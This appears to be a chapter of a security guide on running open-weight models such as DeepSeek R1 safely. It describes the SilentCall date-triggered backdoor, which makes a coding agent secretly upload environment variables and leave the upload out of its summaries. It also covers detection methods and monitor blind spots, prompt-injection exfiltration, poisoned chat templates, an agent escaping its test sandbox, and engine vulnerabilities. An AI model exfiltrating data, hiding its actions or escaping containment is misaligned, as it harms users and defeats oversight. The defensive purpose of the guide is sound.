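*SilentCall*, by Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), describes the experiment most relevant to anyone who runs an agent. They altered 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models that complete programming tasks by running shell commands. When the system prompt gave a date in 2026, the model ran the command the user needed and added another that uploaded the computer's environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys.

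The backdoor activated on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of others. No reply from the backdoored model mentioned the upload, whereas an unaltered model that saw the same upload in its history mentioned it more than 90% of the time. Someone who reads only the agent's summary of its work would therefore not learn about the upload.

Benchmarks did not help identify the altered models. Pallakonda and colleagues ran 18 of them, and the altered 8-billion-parameter models averaged between 55.4 and 56.1, compared with 55.5 for the original. The smaller altered models lost about six points, but a harmless version trained on the same conversations lost seven. Four tests of safety, bias and factual accuracy didn't distinguish the altered models from the harmless ones either, and the altered models did better on one of them.

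Three other methods did detect the backdoor.

#### Sampling at a high temperature

Raising the temperature changes each token's probability as follows, after which the software rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new probability ∝ old probability^(1 ÷ temperature)

Suppose the token that would start the malicious command has a probability of 0.01% and the normal one has 99.99%. At a temperature of 2, the unlikely token's probability rises to about 1%. A behaviour that normally appears only with its trigger can then appear by chance without it.

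Pallakonda and colleagues gave the models ordinary requests without the trigger. At a temperature of 2, between 2.1% and 4.1% of the altered models' answers included the malicious upload. The harmless versions never produced it in 12,000 attempts. They propose flagging a model if the upload appears in more than 0.5% of 3,000 answers. This rule caught every altered model and flagged neither of the harmless ones.

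The catch is that the researchers knew what to look for. They searched for the exact storage address, which a real user wouldn't know. They suggest using a classifier to recognise dangerous commands instead, but haven't tested this with other payloads. Their own classifier wrongly flags 16.35% of legitimate commands. If that rate held at a high temperature, and each answer contained one legitimate command, the numbers for 3,000 answers would be:

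false alarms: 3,000 × 16.35% ≈ 490

real uploads: 3,000 × 2.1% to 4.1% ≈ 62 to 124

The user would learn very little from the number of alarms. Reading the alarms might still reveal a backdoor, because dozens of unrelated requests would have led to uploads to the same address.

#### Auditing the weights

The weight audit compares how much the suspect model's weights differ from its base model's with how much a harmless version's weights differ from them. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of numbers. The value is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

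| Model | Harmless retraining | Backdoored retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 |

The backdoored version moved further at both sizes, but the harmless 8-billion-parameter model moved four times as far as the backdoored 4-billion one, so no single threshold would work for both. The auditor therefore has to train a harmless version of the same model with the same recipe, and a malicious publisher can lie about the recipe. The computation takes only about half an hour on four server GPUs for models this small. The experiment included only one harmless model at each size, which is too few to estimate a false-positive rate.

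#### Checking each tool call

The upload has to appear as a tool call before it can do harm, so a monitor can check each call before it runs. Pallakonda and colleagues used a small classifier, with 66 million parameters, to label each call safe, warning or critical. For each critical call, a language model then reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call. They tested this on 10,007 calls, 3,181 of them malicious.

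| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | Legitimate calls flagged | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| Classifier and Qwen3.5-0.8B | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |
| Classifier and Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| Classifier and gpt-5-nano | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |

An agent that makes 200 legitimate calls a day would trigger about 33 false alarms with the classifier alone, and three or four with the 2-billion-parameter judge added. The smallest judge made detection slightly worse by approving two uploads that the classifier had caught. In both cases the user had been asking about access keys for the same storage service, so the upload looked relevant.

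All 3,181 malicious calls carried the same payload, so the 100% figure shows only that the monitor recognises one blatant theft of passwords in thousands of different conversations. The test did not measure whether the monitor would catch a subtler payload, such as a web search that includes the user's name and location. The false-positive rates are more reliable because the legitimate calls covered thousands of different commands.

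### Testing behaviour without access to the weights

A much simpler test would also have exposed SilentCall. Its trigger was the year, so a user could have sent the same request with different years in the system prompt and compared the tool calls. The backdoor fired on more than 99% of triggered requests, so one request per year would almost certainly have been enough.

The same approach works for any trigger that someone can guess. The tester writes a set of typical tasks, changes one detail at a time and looks for differences in the result. Useful details include:

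- dates, including several years ahead
- the user's company, country and language
- the names of the programs and projects the user works on
- unusual tokens that the tokenizer file lists but ordinary text never contains

Some backdoors need several attempts. BadEngram's lowest success rate with its trigger was 47.8%, and the chance of seeing a backdoor like that at least once in five attempts is:

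1 − 0.522⁵ ≈ 96%

These tests depend on trying the right trigger. They are good for checking whether the model responds to a specific one, such as the company's name, but bad for finding out whether it has any backdoor at all. The tester also has to examine the whole output. In the Linux demonstration, the bug fix was always correct, and only the extra line revealed the backdoor.

### What an alarm means

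As with pickle scanners, most alarms are false if backdoors are rare. As an illustration, suppose that 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Nobody knows the real share of backdoored models, and no scanner has shown these rates on a realistic mix. Among 10,000 models:

backdoored models flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90

clean models flagged: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495

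share of flagged models that are backdoored: 90 ÷ (90 + 495) ≈ 15%

About six out of seven alarms are false, but that share depends heavily on where the model came from. If only 1 official release in 10,000 had a backdoor, about 0.2% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct.

A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. With the same error rates, it would flag 81 of the 90 backdoored models and about 25 of the 495 clean ones, so 77% of the models flagged by both tests would have a backdoor. Two tests that react to retraining would help much less, because they would flag the same clean models.

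A scanner that names a candidate trigger is especially useful because the user can test the candidate by adding it to the start of new prompts. If a meaningless string makes the model answer every question with the same sentence, the scanner's false-positive rate hardly matters. The user can't check a bare z-score or a label such as "suspicious" this way.

In this example, passing the scan lowers the risk that a model has a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%. That assumes the scanner catches 90% of the backdoors attackers use, but Microsoft's 88% detection rate is for a type of backdoor its scanner was designed to find.

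### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may not completely solve the problem. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable to anyone with a realistic amount of computing power.

One proof shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor from testers who can run a model but not look inside it. The attacker adds a part that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature and changes the output only if it does. Producing a valid signature without the attacker's secret key is infeasible, so testers can't find an input on which the altered model behaves differently with any practical number of queries. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which much of internet security also depends on. However, someone who has the weights might notice the part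 that checks signatures.

The other proof covers testers who have the full model and its training data. The attacker trains the model honestly but secretly chooses some of the numbers that training is supposed to draw at random. Telling these from truly random numbers is as hard as a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. The proof applies to simple networks in which some of the weights stay random, and nobody has extended it to a large language model trained in the usual way.

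These proofs rule out a scanner that can certify any model as clean. They don't show that real attackers use such methods, or that ordinary backdoors are hard to find. All demonstrations on open models so far have used ordinary training or direct edits, which can leave traces.

### The gap between tested models and R1

A more immediate problem is that these methods have only been tested on models much smaller than R1. The largest model in Microsoft's tests had 14 billion parameters, and R1 has 48 times as many. The largest tested had 9 billion for the activation-matching method, 8 billion for SilentCall and under 4 billion for Tanveer's weight comparison.

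Subtracting weights should work at any size, but it is hard to say how size would affect the other methods. Large models tend to memorise more of their training text, which might help Microsoft's scanner. But Microsoft's team added its backdoors by retraining finished models, and a few poisoned documents among the trillions of tokens in R1's original training might leave a fainter trace. Another complication is that a backdoor could sit in R1 experts that ordinary prompts rarely use. Running the scanner would also require enough memory for the whole model and software that reports attention at every layer, which inference engines normally don't do.

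Test models of the right size exist. The trading firm Jane Street ran a public puzzle using three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with 671 billion parameters, and released their full weights. According to a contestant's account, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, the organisers apparently used 20,000 GPU hours to train them. The contestants first tried a wide variety of random prompts, which didn't work. Models like these would test a scanner much better than another model with 8 billion parameters.

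### What different users can run

An individual with the official R1 gets little from the weight-based methods. Matching hashes already show that the copy is unaltered, and the scanners are untested at this size. It is more useful to spend an afternoon sending typical requests with different dates, names and languages, on an isolated machine that records every tool call. High-temperature sampling is also possible. At 28 tokens a second, the speed of the fastest home-server setup described earlier, 3,000 answers of up to 2,000 tokens would take at most:

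3,000 × 2,000 ÷ 28 ≈ 214,000 seconds, or about 60 hours

The test takes a long weekend of computing and has only worked with a known payload, so it is probably worthwhile only for someone who plans to give the model real access. If a stranger retrained the model, switching to the official version is much less work than running any of these tests.

A company can do more, particularly with models of up to about 14 billion parameters. It can compare every retrained model with its official base, run a scanner like Microsoft's on a single server, and rerun a set of paired prompts based on its own name, products and software after each update. If it buys a custom model, it can ask for the training data and recipe as part of the contract and train a harmless version for comparison. If a test raises an alarm, the company should search for the trigger before accusing the supplier.

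Of the three, only a model hub can reuse the same preparation across thousands of models. It can compare uploads with the base models they name, build labelled sets of adapters for the most popular bases, and train reference models once for everyone. But even a 5% false-positive rate would produce over 160,000 false alarms across the 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face, far too many for people to investigate. A hub would have to start with the most downloaded retrained models and publish the measurements along with the verdicts, so that users can see whether a model was flagged because it has changed a lot or because a particular phrase makes it run a command.

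## Running the model so that a missed problem does little harm

No test can show that R1's weights are free of backdoors, so the remaining defence is to limit what each part of the setup can access. This includes the inference engine, which is a large, fast-changing program with ordinary security flaws.

### Flaws in the engines

Some flaws need only a malformed model file. A GGUF file states the dimensions of each block of weights, and llama.cpp multiplies them to work out the block's size in memory. The result is a 64-bit number, which starts again from zero at 2⁶⁴. A malicious file can state dimensions that take it just past that point:

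true size = 2⁶⁴ + 4,194,304 bytes

calculated size = 4,194,304 bytes

The file then passes the size check, and llama.cpp later writes past the end of the memory it set aside. An attacker who controls the data written there may be able to run code. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes this flaw and gives a similar 4 MB example.

OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) covers an earlier overflow in the same parser. The fix was incomplete, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27940* (2026) describes a way to bypass it. Openwall's *Security Advisory* (2026) reported more parser flaws in May, and Underhill's *DEF CON 34* (2026) reported ten llama.cpp vulnerabilities presented at that hacking conference in August. Given this record, it would be unwise to treat every GGUF file as harmless, even though GGUF weights contain no program.

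A similar mistake in Ollama leaks data. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), an attacker sends the server a GGUF file that declares a block of weights longer than the file. While quantizing it, Ollama reads past the end into neighbouring memory and saves the contents as part of the new model. The attacker then has the server upload that model elsewhere. The leaked memory can include access keys and other users' conversations. CERT/CC's *Ollama GGUF Quantization Remote Memory Leak* (2026) describes a very similar flaw under another number. It listed no patch in April, so it is unclear whether one update fixes both. A third Ollama flaw, described in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65315* (2026), lets an attacker crash the server with a file of less than 1 KB.

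Several vLLM flaws allowed remote code to run even when the user had refused it. The Nixpkgs Security Tracker, which follows flaws in packaged software, lists one that ran a repository's Python files at startup regardless of the user's setting. It lists another in vLLM's own code for Kimi K2.5 and NemotronVL, which always enabled remote code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026) describes a case where loading one repository ran code from a second. In NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026), the safety check was an assertion, which Python skips in its optimized mode.

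An attacker needs access to the server to exploit other vLLM flaws. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2018* covers unsafe loading of data that users send. NVD's *CVE-2026-22778* describes how an invalid image produced an error message that revealed a memory address. An attacker could combine that address with a flaw in an image decoder to run code. GitLab adds that this vulnerability affects only servers running a video model.

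SGLang has the worst recent record. In April 2026, CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, warned that a malicious model could run code through SGLang's function for ranking search results. The function ran the model's chat template without Jinja2's restricted mode. llama-cpp-python had the same flaw two years earlier. Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760* lists the version that fixes the SGLang flaw.

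Ten more flaws followed, all unpatched when CERT/CC published them. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) describes three flaws in the mode for images and other media. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) describes one in a backup feature for mixture-of-experts models. CERT/CC published the last six on 30 July. They include ways to bypass SGLang's list of forbidden pickle functions and to copy all the weights off the server. Copying R1's weights does no harm because anyone can download them, but copying the weights of a model that a company had retrained on private data would.

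| Engine | Flaw | What the attacker needs | Possible result | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | CVE-2026-33298 | A user who loads a malicious GGUF file | Code runs | b7824 |
| llama.cpp | CVE-2026-27940 | The same | Memory overwritten | b8146 |
| llama.cpp | CVE-2026-137567 | Access to the optional RPC server | Crash, or code runs | b12658 |
| Ollama | CVE-2026-7482 | Access to the server | Memory leaks | 0.17.1 |
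| vLLM | CVE-2025-62164 | Access to the server | Crash, perhaps code runs | 0.11.1 |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-22807 | A user who loads a malicious repository | Code runs | 0.14.0 |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-22778 | Access to a server with a video model | Code runs | 0.14.1 |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-27893 | A malicious repository of one of two model types | Code runs | 0.18.0 |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-41523 | A malicious model, and Python in optimized mode | Code runs | 0.22.0 |
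| SGLang | CVE-2026-5760 | A malicious model and a ranking request | Code runs | 0.5.11 |
| SGLang | Ten flaws, May to July 2026 | Mostly just access to the server, some with an optional feature on | Code runs, or keys or weights leak | No patch at publication |

The RPC server in the third row spreads a model over several machines. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) notes that an attacker can exploit the server's flaw without logging in, and Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, dates the fix to 24 November. Most people who run R1 on one computer don't need this server and can leave it off.

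Exploiting any flaw in the table requires a malicious model or access to the server. Loading only official files or one's own conversions, and keeping the server off the network, therefore protects against nearly all of them, even before updating. Updating still matters, but it needn't be automatic. In May 2026 the personal site Borecraft described unpatched flaws in Ollama's automatic updater for Windows and advised turning it off.

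### Servers left open to the internet

By default, Ollama accepts connections only from its own computer and requires no login. Once somebody opens it to the network, any stranger can use its models or add new ones. Rapid7 scanned for such servers on 10 November 2026 and found 7,675. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that 4,209 of them (54.8%) showed signs of outside access. On 1,817 servers, the list of models included one loaded from a bare IP address. Loading a model this way shows the owner of that address that the server accepts commands and can connect to outside machines. On 55 servers, model names contained encoded paths to files such as the system's password file, though nothing shows that the attackers obtained the files.

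Counts of open servers differ widely. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack) found over 25,000 Ollama servers in April 2026. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports 36,769 exposed AI endpoints of all kinds in September, only 2% of which required a login. The largest count, 175,000 Ollama hosts (SC Media, *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*), is a running total from a 293-day scan, and 23,000 hosts accounted for most of the activity (Jasper_The_Rasper, 2026, *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*, a repost of a news article). *Ollama Vulnerability* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives an estimate of over 300,000 servers affected by the memory leak. The number open on any given day is probably in the thousands or tens of thousands, and it is growing. The scanning company Censys found 63% more exposed AI infrastructure after nine months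 (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*).

Attackers can find one of these servers even if it is open for only an afternoon. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that received their first malicious request within five hours and 426,832 requests in four weeks. About three quarters of the requests only gathered information, such as which models the server had.

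### Which parts can send data out

Weights can't open a network connection, but several other parts of a local setup can:

| Part | How data can leave | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | An attacker exploits a flaw, or the user picks a model that runs in the cloud | Updates, official builds, `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1` |
| Remote code | The Python files do anything the user can do | Leaving trust_remote_code off |
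| Telemetry | The program reports usage to its makers, as vLLM does by default | `VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS=1` |
| Libraries | They contact the hub to look for files | `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` |
| Chat interface and plug-ins | They load outside images or call online services | Plain-text display, no unneeded plug-ins |
| Tools | The model chooses what to search for or send | Few tools, no outgoing network |

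Cloud models are easy to overlook because Ollama lists them beside local models. Their names end in `:cloud`, and they run on Ollama's servers, so prompts sent to them leave the machine. According to Cornelißen, 79% of the open servers listed at least one cloud model.

The chat interface can leak data even if the model has no tools. Suppose a hidden instruction makes the model end its answer with an image link whose address contains a sentence from a private document. If the interface shows images, the user's browser requests that address automatically, and whoever runs the site can read the sentence in its log. Blocking the engine's network access doesn't prevent this, because the browser sends the request.

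### A locked-down setup

These steps work for any engine. The commands are for Docker, a common program for running containers, which are isolated environments with their own files and network.

1. **Create a separate user account without administrator rights.** A compromised engine then can't open the documents, browser passwords or keys in the user's own account. The new account should not belong to the `docker` group, whose members can take over the whole machine.
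2. **Run the engine in a container or virtual machine, as an ordinary user.** It then sees only the folders it has been given.
3. **Make the model folder read-only.** In Docker this takes `:ro` after the folder's name. An attacker who gets into the engine then can't alter the weights or template and leave the change behind for later sessions. Ollama needs to write to its folder to add models, so llama.cpp is simpler here.
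4. **Cut off outgoing connections.** This blocks theft of data and the download of further malware, whichever part is at fault. Docker's `--internal` option creates a network with no route out. A small second container with a fixed forwarding rule can pass users' requests in.
5. **Bind the server to the local machine.** Only programs on the same computer can then connect to it. The address is `127.0.0.1`, whereas `0.0.0.0` accepts connections from everywhere.
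6. **Remove stored credentials.** A break-in then yields no passwords or access keys. Running a downloaded model doesn't require a Hugging Face token or a cloud login.

Docker makes the fifth step easy to get wrong. Ollama's example uses `-p 11434:11434`, which opens the port to other machines. Cornelißen warns that a rule in ufw, a common Linux firewall, doesn't help because Docker's traffic bypasses it. The safe form is `-p 127.0.0.1:11434:11434` on Docker 28.0.0 or later. Older versions could still let in machines on the same local network. Colleagues who need access should connect through a VPN or a proxy that requires a login.

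A model server that accepts connections from beyond the local machine is exposed even behind a home router. In August 2026, Oasis Security disclosed a flaw in NemoClaw, Nvidia's agent software, which opened Ollama to such connections. *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Exposes Ollama to Persistent Attack* (Cross, 2026) explains that a malicious web page could then reach Ollama through DNS rebinding. The page's domain name first points to the attacker's site and then switches to the victim's Ollama server, so the browser treats both as the same site. The page could rewrite a model's chat template to add hidden instructions to every later conversation, and checking the template only at download would not have caught the change. Nvidia has patched the flaw, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026).

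The last step is worthwhile because attackers look for credentials. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed AI systems in which the attackers harvested credentials and installed programs to mine cryptocurrency.

### Where containers fall short

All containers on a machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a program that exploits a kernel flaw can escape its container. A careless setting can also undo the isolation. For example, if a container has access to Docker's control socket, a program inside it can start a new container with access to the machine's entire disk.

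GPU access weakens the boundary further. The engine has to send requests directly to the GPU driver, a large program that runs inside the host's kernel, and any request could exploit a flaw in the driver. Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which connects containers to its GPUs, adds another risk. Before version 1.17.8, released in July 2025, a malicious container image could use a flaw in the toolkit (CVE-2025-23266) to take over the host. The engine's image therefore needs the same care as the model, including an official source and a recorded hash.

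A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes escape much harder. The host can give it a whole GPU, which the guest runs with its own driver, but other programs on the host can't use that GPU in the meantime. On Apple computers, Docker containers normally can't use the GPU at all. The practical choice there is a separate user account on a Mac used for nothing else, with outgoing connections blocked at the router.

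A container with no network access is good enough for most people running an official model. A virtual machine or a spare computer is safer for a model retrained by a stranger, or for remote code that you haven't read.

### Checking that the network is blocked

A quiet network proves little, because a backdoor or malicious program may send data only under rare conditions. The user needs to show that an attempt to send data fails:

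1. Before turning on the block, run `curl -m 5 https://example.com` inside the container. It should succeed. Many container images don't include `curl`, and without this first run the user could mistake "command not found" for a working block.
2. Turn on the block and run the same command from the same container and account. It should now fail.
3. Repeat the test with a numerical address, over IPv6 as well as IPv4, and with a device on the local network, such as the router or a file server. A rule that covers only one of these leaves the others open.
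4. Look up a domain name. If the lookup works, data can leak out as part of the name. Docker fixed a flaw of this kind in its internal networks in 2024.
5. Record the machine's traffic on the router while the model loads and answers questions. Any outside address needs an explanation.
6. Restart the machine and test again, since some firewall rules disappear on a restart. Repeat after every update.

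Incoming access needs its own test from another network, such as a phone's mobile connection. For Ollama, Cornelißen suggests requesting `http://<public-IP>:11434/api/tags`. If the request returns a list of models, even an empty one, the server is open. A timeout is a good sign but doesn't rule out access through another port, IPv6, or a forgotten tunnel.

### Models that act through tools

In the setup so far, the model only writes text. Once a program carries out the model's tool calls, a hidden instruction or a backdoor can do damage directly. R1-0528 did badly in CAISI's hijacking tests, so R1 is a poor candidate for broad permissions. Of the 175,000 Ollama hosts in the scan, 48% had tool calling, and SC Media quotes SentinelOne's researchers as warning that such a server "can execute privileged operations".

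ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes three of the five malicious GGUF models that Düzgün found in November 2026. Whenever the user typed "What is", the chat template inserted an instruction for a coding agent with command-line access to download and run a script. People had downloaded the three models 482 times. The script download would have failed on a machine without outgoing network access.

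#### Permissions

A model may ignore an instruction such as "don't touch the payroll folder", but the surrounding software enforces permissions that limit what the model can do. An agent that summarises reports needs to read only one folder, and a full command line would let it do anything its account can do.

It also helps to consider permissions together. Data theft requires access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send data out, a combination Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three blocks the theft, and the way to send data out is usually the easiest to remove.

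A model could escape through any exception to a network block. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped their test environment through the program that supplied it with software packages. Installing the needed packages in advance is safer than letting an agent fetch them.

#### Approvals

Asking a person to approve every call doesn't work for long. If an agent makes 200 calls a day and each takes 10 seconds to check, the total is:

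200 × 10 = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes

After a week of approving every action, most people will approve without reading. Users should only have to approve actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, sending a message, making a payment, or publishing code. The agent can do the rest freely on a copy of the files that the user can throw away.

The approval screen has to show the exact command and its full arguments, because the model's own description can leave out what a call does. The altered models in the SilentCall experiment never mentioned the upload they had made. The program that runs the calls should keep the log and store it where the agent can't change it. An automatic monitor like the one in that experiment can help sort the calls for review.

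A command's name can also mislead the person approving it. "Run the tests" sounds harmless, but if the model has just written the tests, they can contain any code. Coding agents therefore need an isolated environment even when a person approves their commands.

#### Generated code

Isolating the agent doesn't protect the firm once the agent's code leaves the isolated environment. A developer may run the code on a laptop that stores passwords, or a build server may run it with credentials for the company's website. Someone should read every changed line before the code leaves, including lines that seem unrelated to the task, since a backdoor like Mada's leaves the requested fix intact.

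Some files, such as build scripts, Git hooks, editor task files and lists of packages to install, deserve extra attention because other programs run them automatically. Opening or building the project may be enough to run the code in them.

### A worked example: documents first, then code

Suppose a firm with 15 employees wants R1 to answer questions about its contracts and client files. It buys a Linux server with 512 GB of memory and a 32 GB graphics card, which is enough to run the 404 GB Q4_K_M copy if the routed experts are kept in ordinary memory.

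An employee downloads DeepSeek's official weights on a computer other than the server, checks the hashes, converts the weights with llama.cpp and records the converted file's hash. The file is then moved to the server on a disk. The firm chooses llama.cpp because it can run R1 without the model's Python files. It uses build b12658 or later with the RPC server off, and supplies DeepSeek's chat template by hand. On the server, llama.cpp runs in a container with a read-only model folder and no outbound network access.

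The firm's files are too long to fit into one prompt. At about 450 tokens a page, R1 can take in roughly:

128,000 ÷ 450 ≈ 280 pages

A search program therefore finds relevant passages and adds them to each question. It usually uses a small embedding model, which turns text into numbers that the program can compare by meaning. The embedding model is another download, and its files and code need the same checks as R1's. The program has read-only access to the documents and runs before R1 sees the question, so R1 can't choose which documents to open.

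The search program should also check who is asking. If it puts payroll records into the prompt and the firm relies on R1 to withhold them, somebody will eventually get R1 to output them. Employees log in over the office network, and the program searches only the files each of them may read. The chat page shows plain text, without images or clickable links. Saved conversations contain extracts from client files, so they need the same protection as the originals.

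The main remaining risk is a bad answer. A supplier's PDF could contain a hidden instruction to give a different bank account number. R1 might repeat the false number, but it can't make the payment. Showing the source passages beside the answer helps employees spot mistakes, and the firm should still confirm changed bank details by phone.

Six months later, the firm wants R1 to edit the code of its booking system. The least risky way is to paste in the relevant files and have R1 write a patch, a text listing the changed lines, which a developer reads and applies. This needs no tools and hardly any new security measures. If the firm wants R1 to search the code and run tests by itself, it has to add more:

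| Added for code editing | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| A separate container for the tools, with a copy of the code and no client files | Damage to the real code, and private text ending up in it |
| No Git, cloud or database logins in that container | Publishing code or stealing keys |
| Packages installed in advance | Malicious downloads, and a need for internet access |
| Limits on time, memory and disk space | An endless loop that blocks the server |
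| A log of each command, kept outside the container | Actions missing from the model's summary |
| A developer who reads the whole patch before applying it | Insecure or unrelated changes reaching customers |
| A second reviewer for login, payment and build files | One tired reviewer missing a serious flaw |

The tool container can connect only to the model server. DeepSeek reported that R1 was weaker than V3 at calling tools, so the firm might prefer V3.1 for this job, but it would have to repeat the checks on the new files. Someone has to read the code with either model. In CrowdStrike's baseline tests, 19% of R1's answers were vulnerable. Those tasks were in areas where security mistakes are common, so the rate for routine edits is probably lower, but it won't be zero.

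Suppose the log shows that R1, asked to fix a date error, also tried to send a settings file to an unknown address. The network block stopped it, and the copied settings contained no real passwords. The developer should stop the agent, save the log and the exact prompt, and search the files R1 had read for instructions. If removing a suspicious file stops the attempts and restoring it brings them back, the cause is probably agent hijacking. If the attempts continue with clean input, the developer should check the template and the hashes of the model and engine, then look for a trigger by varying the date and other details in the prompt and running each version several times.
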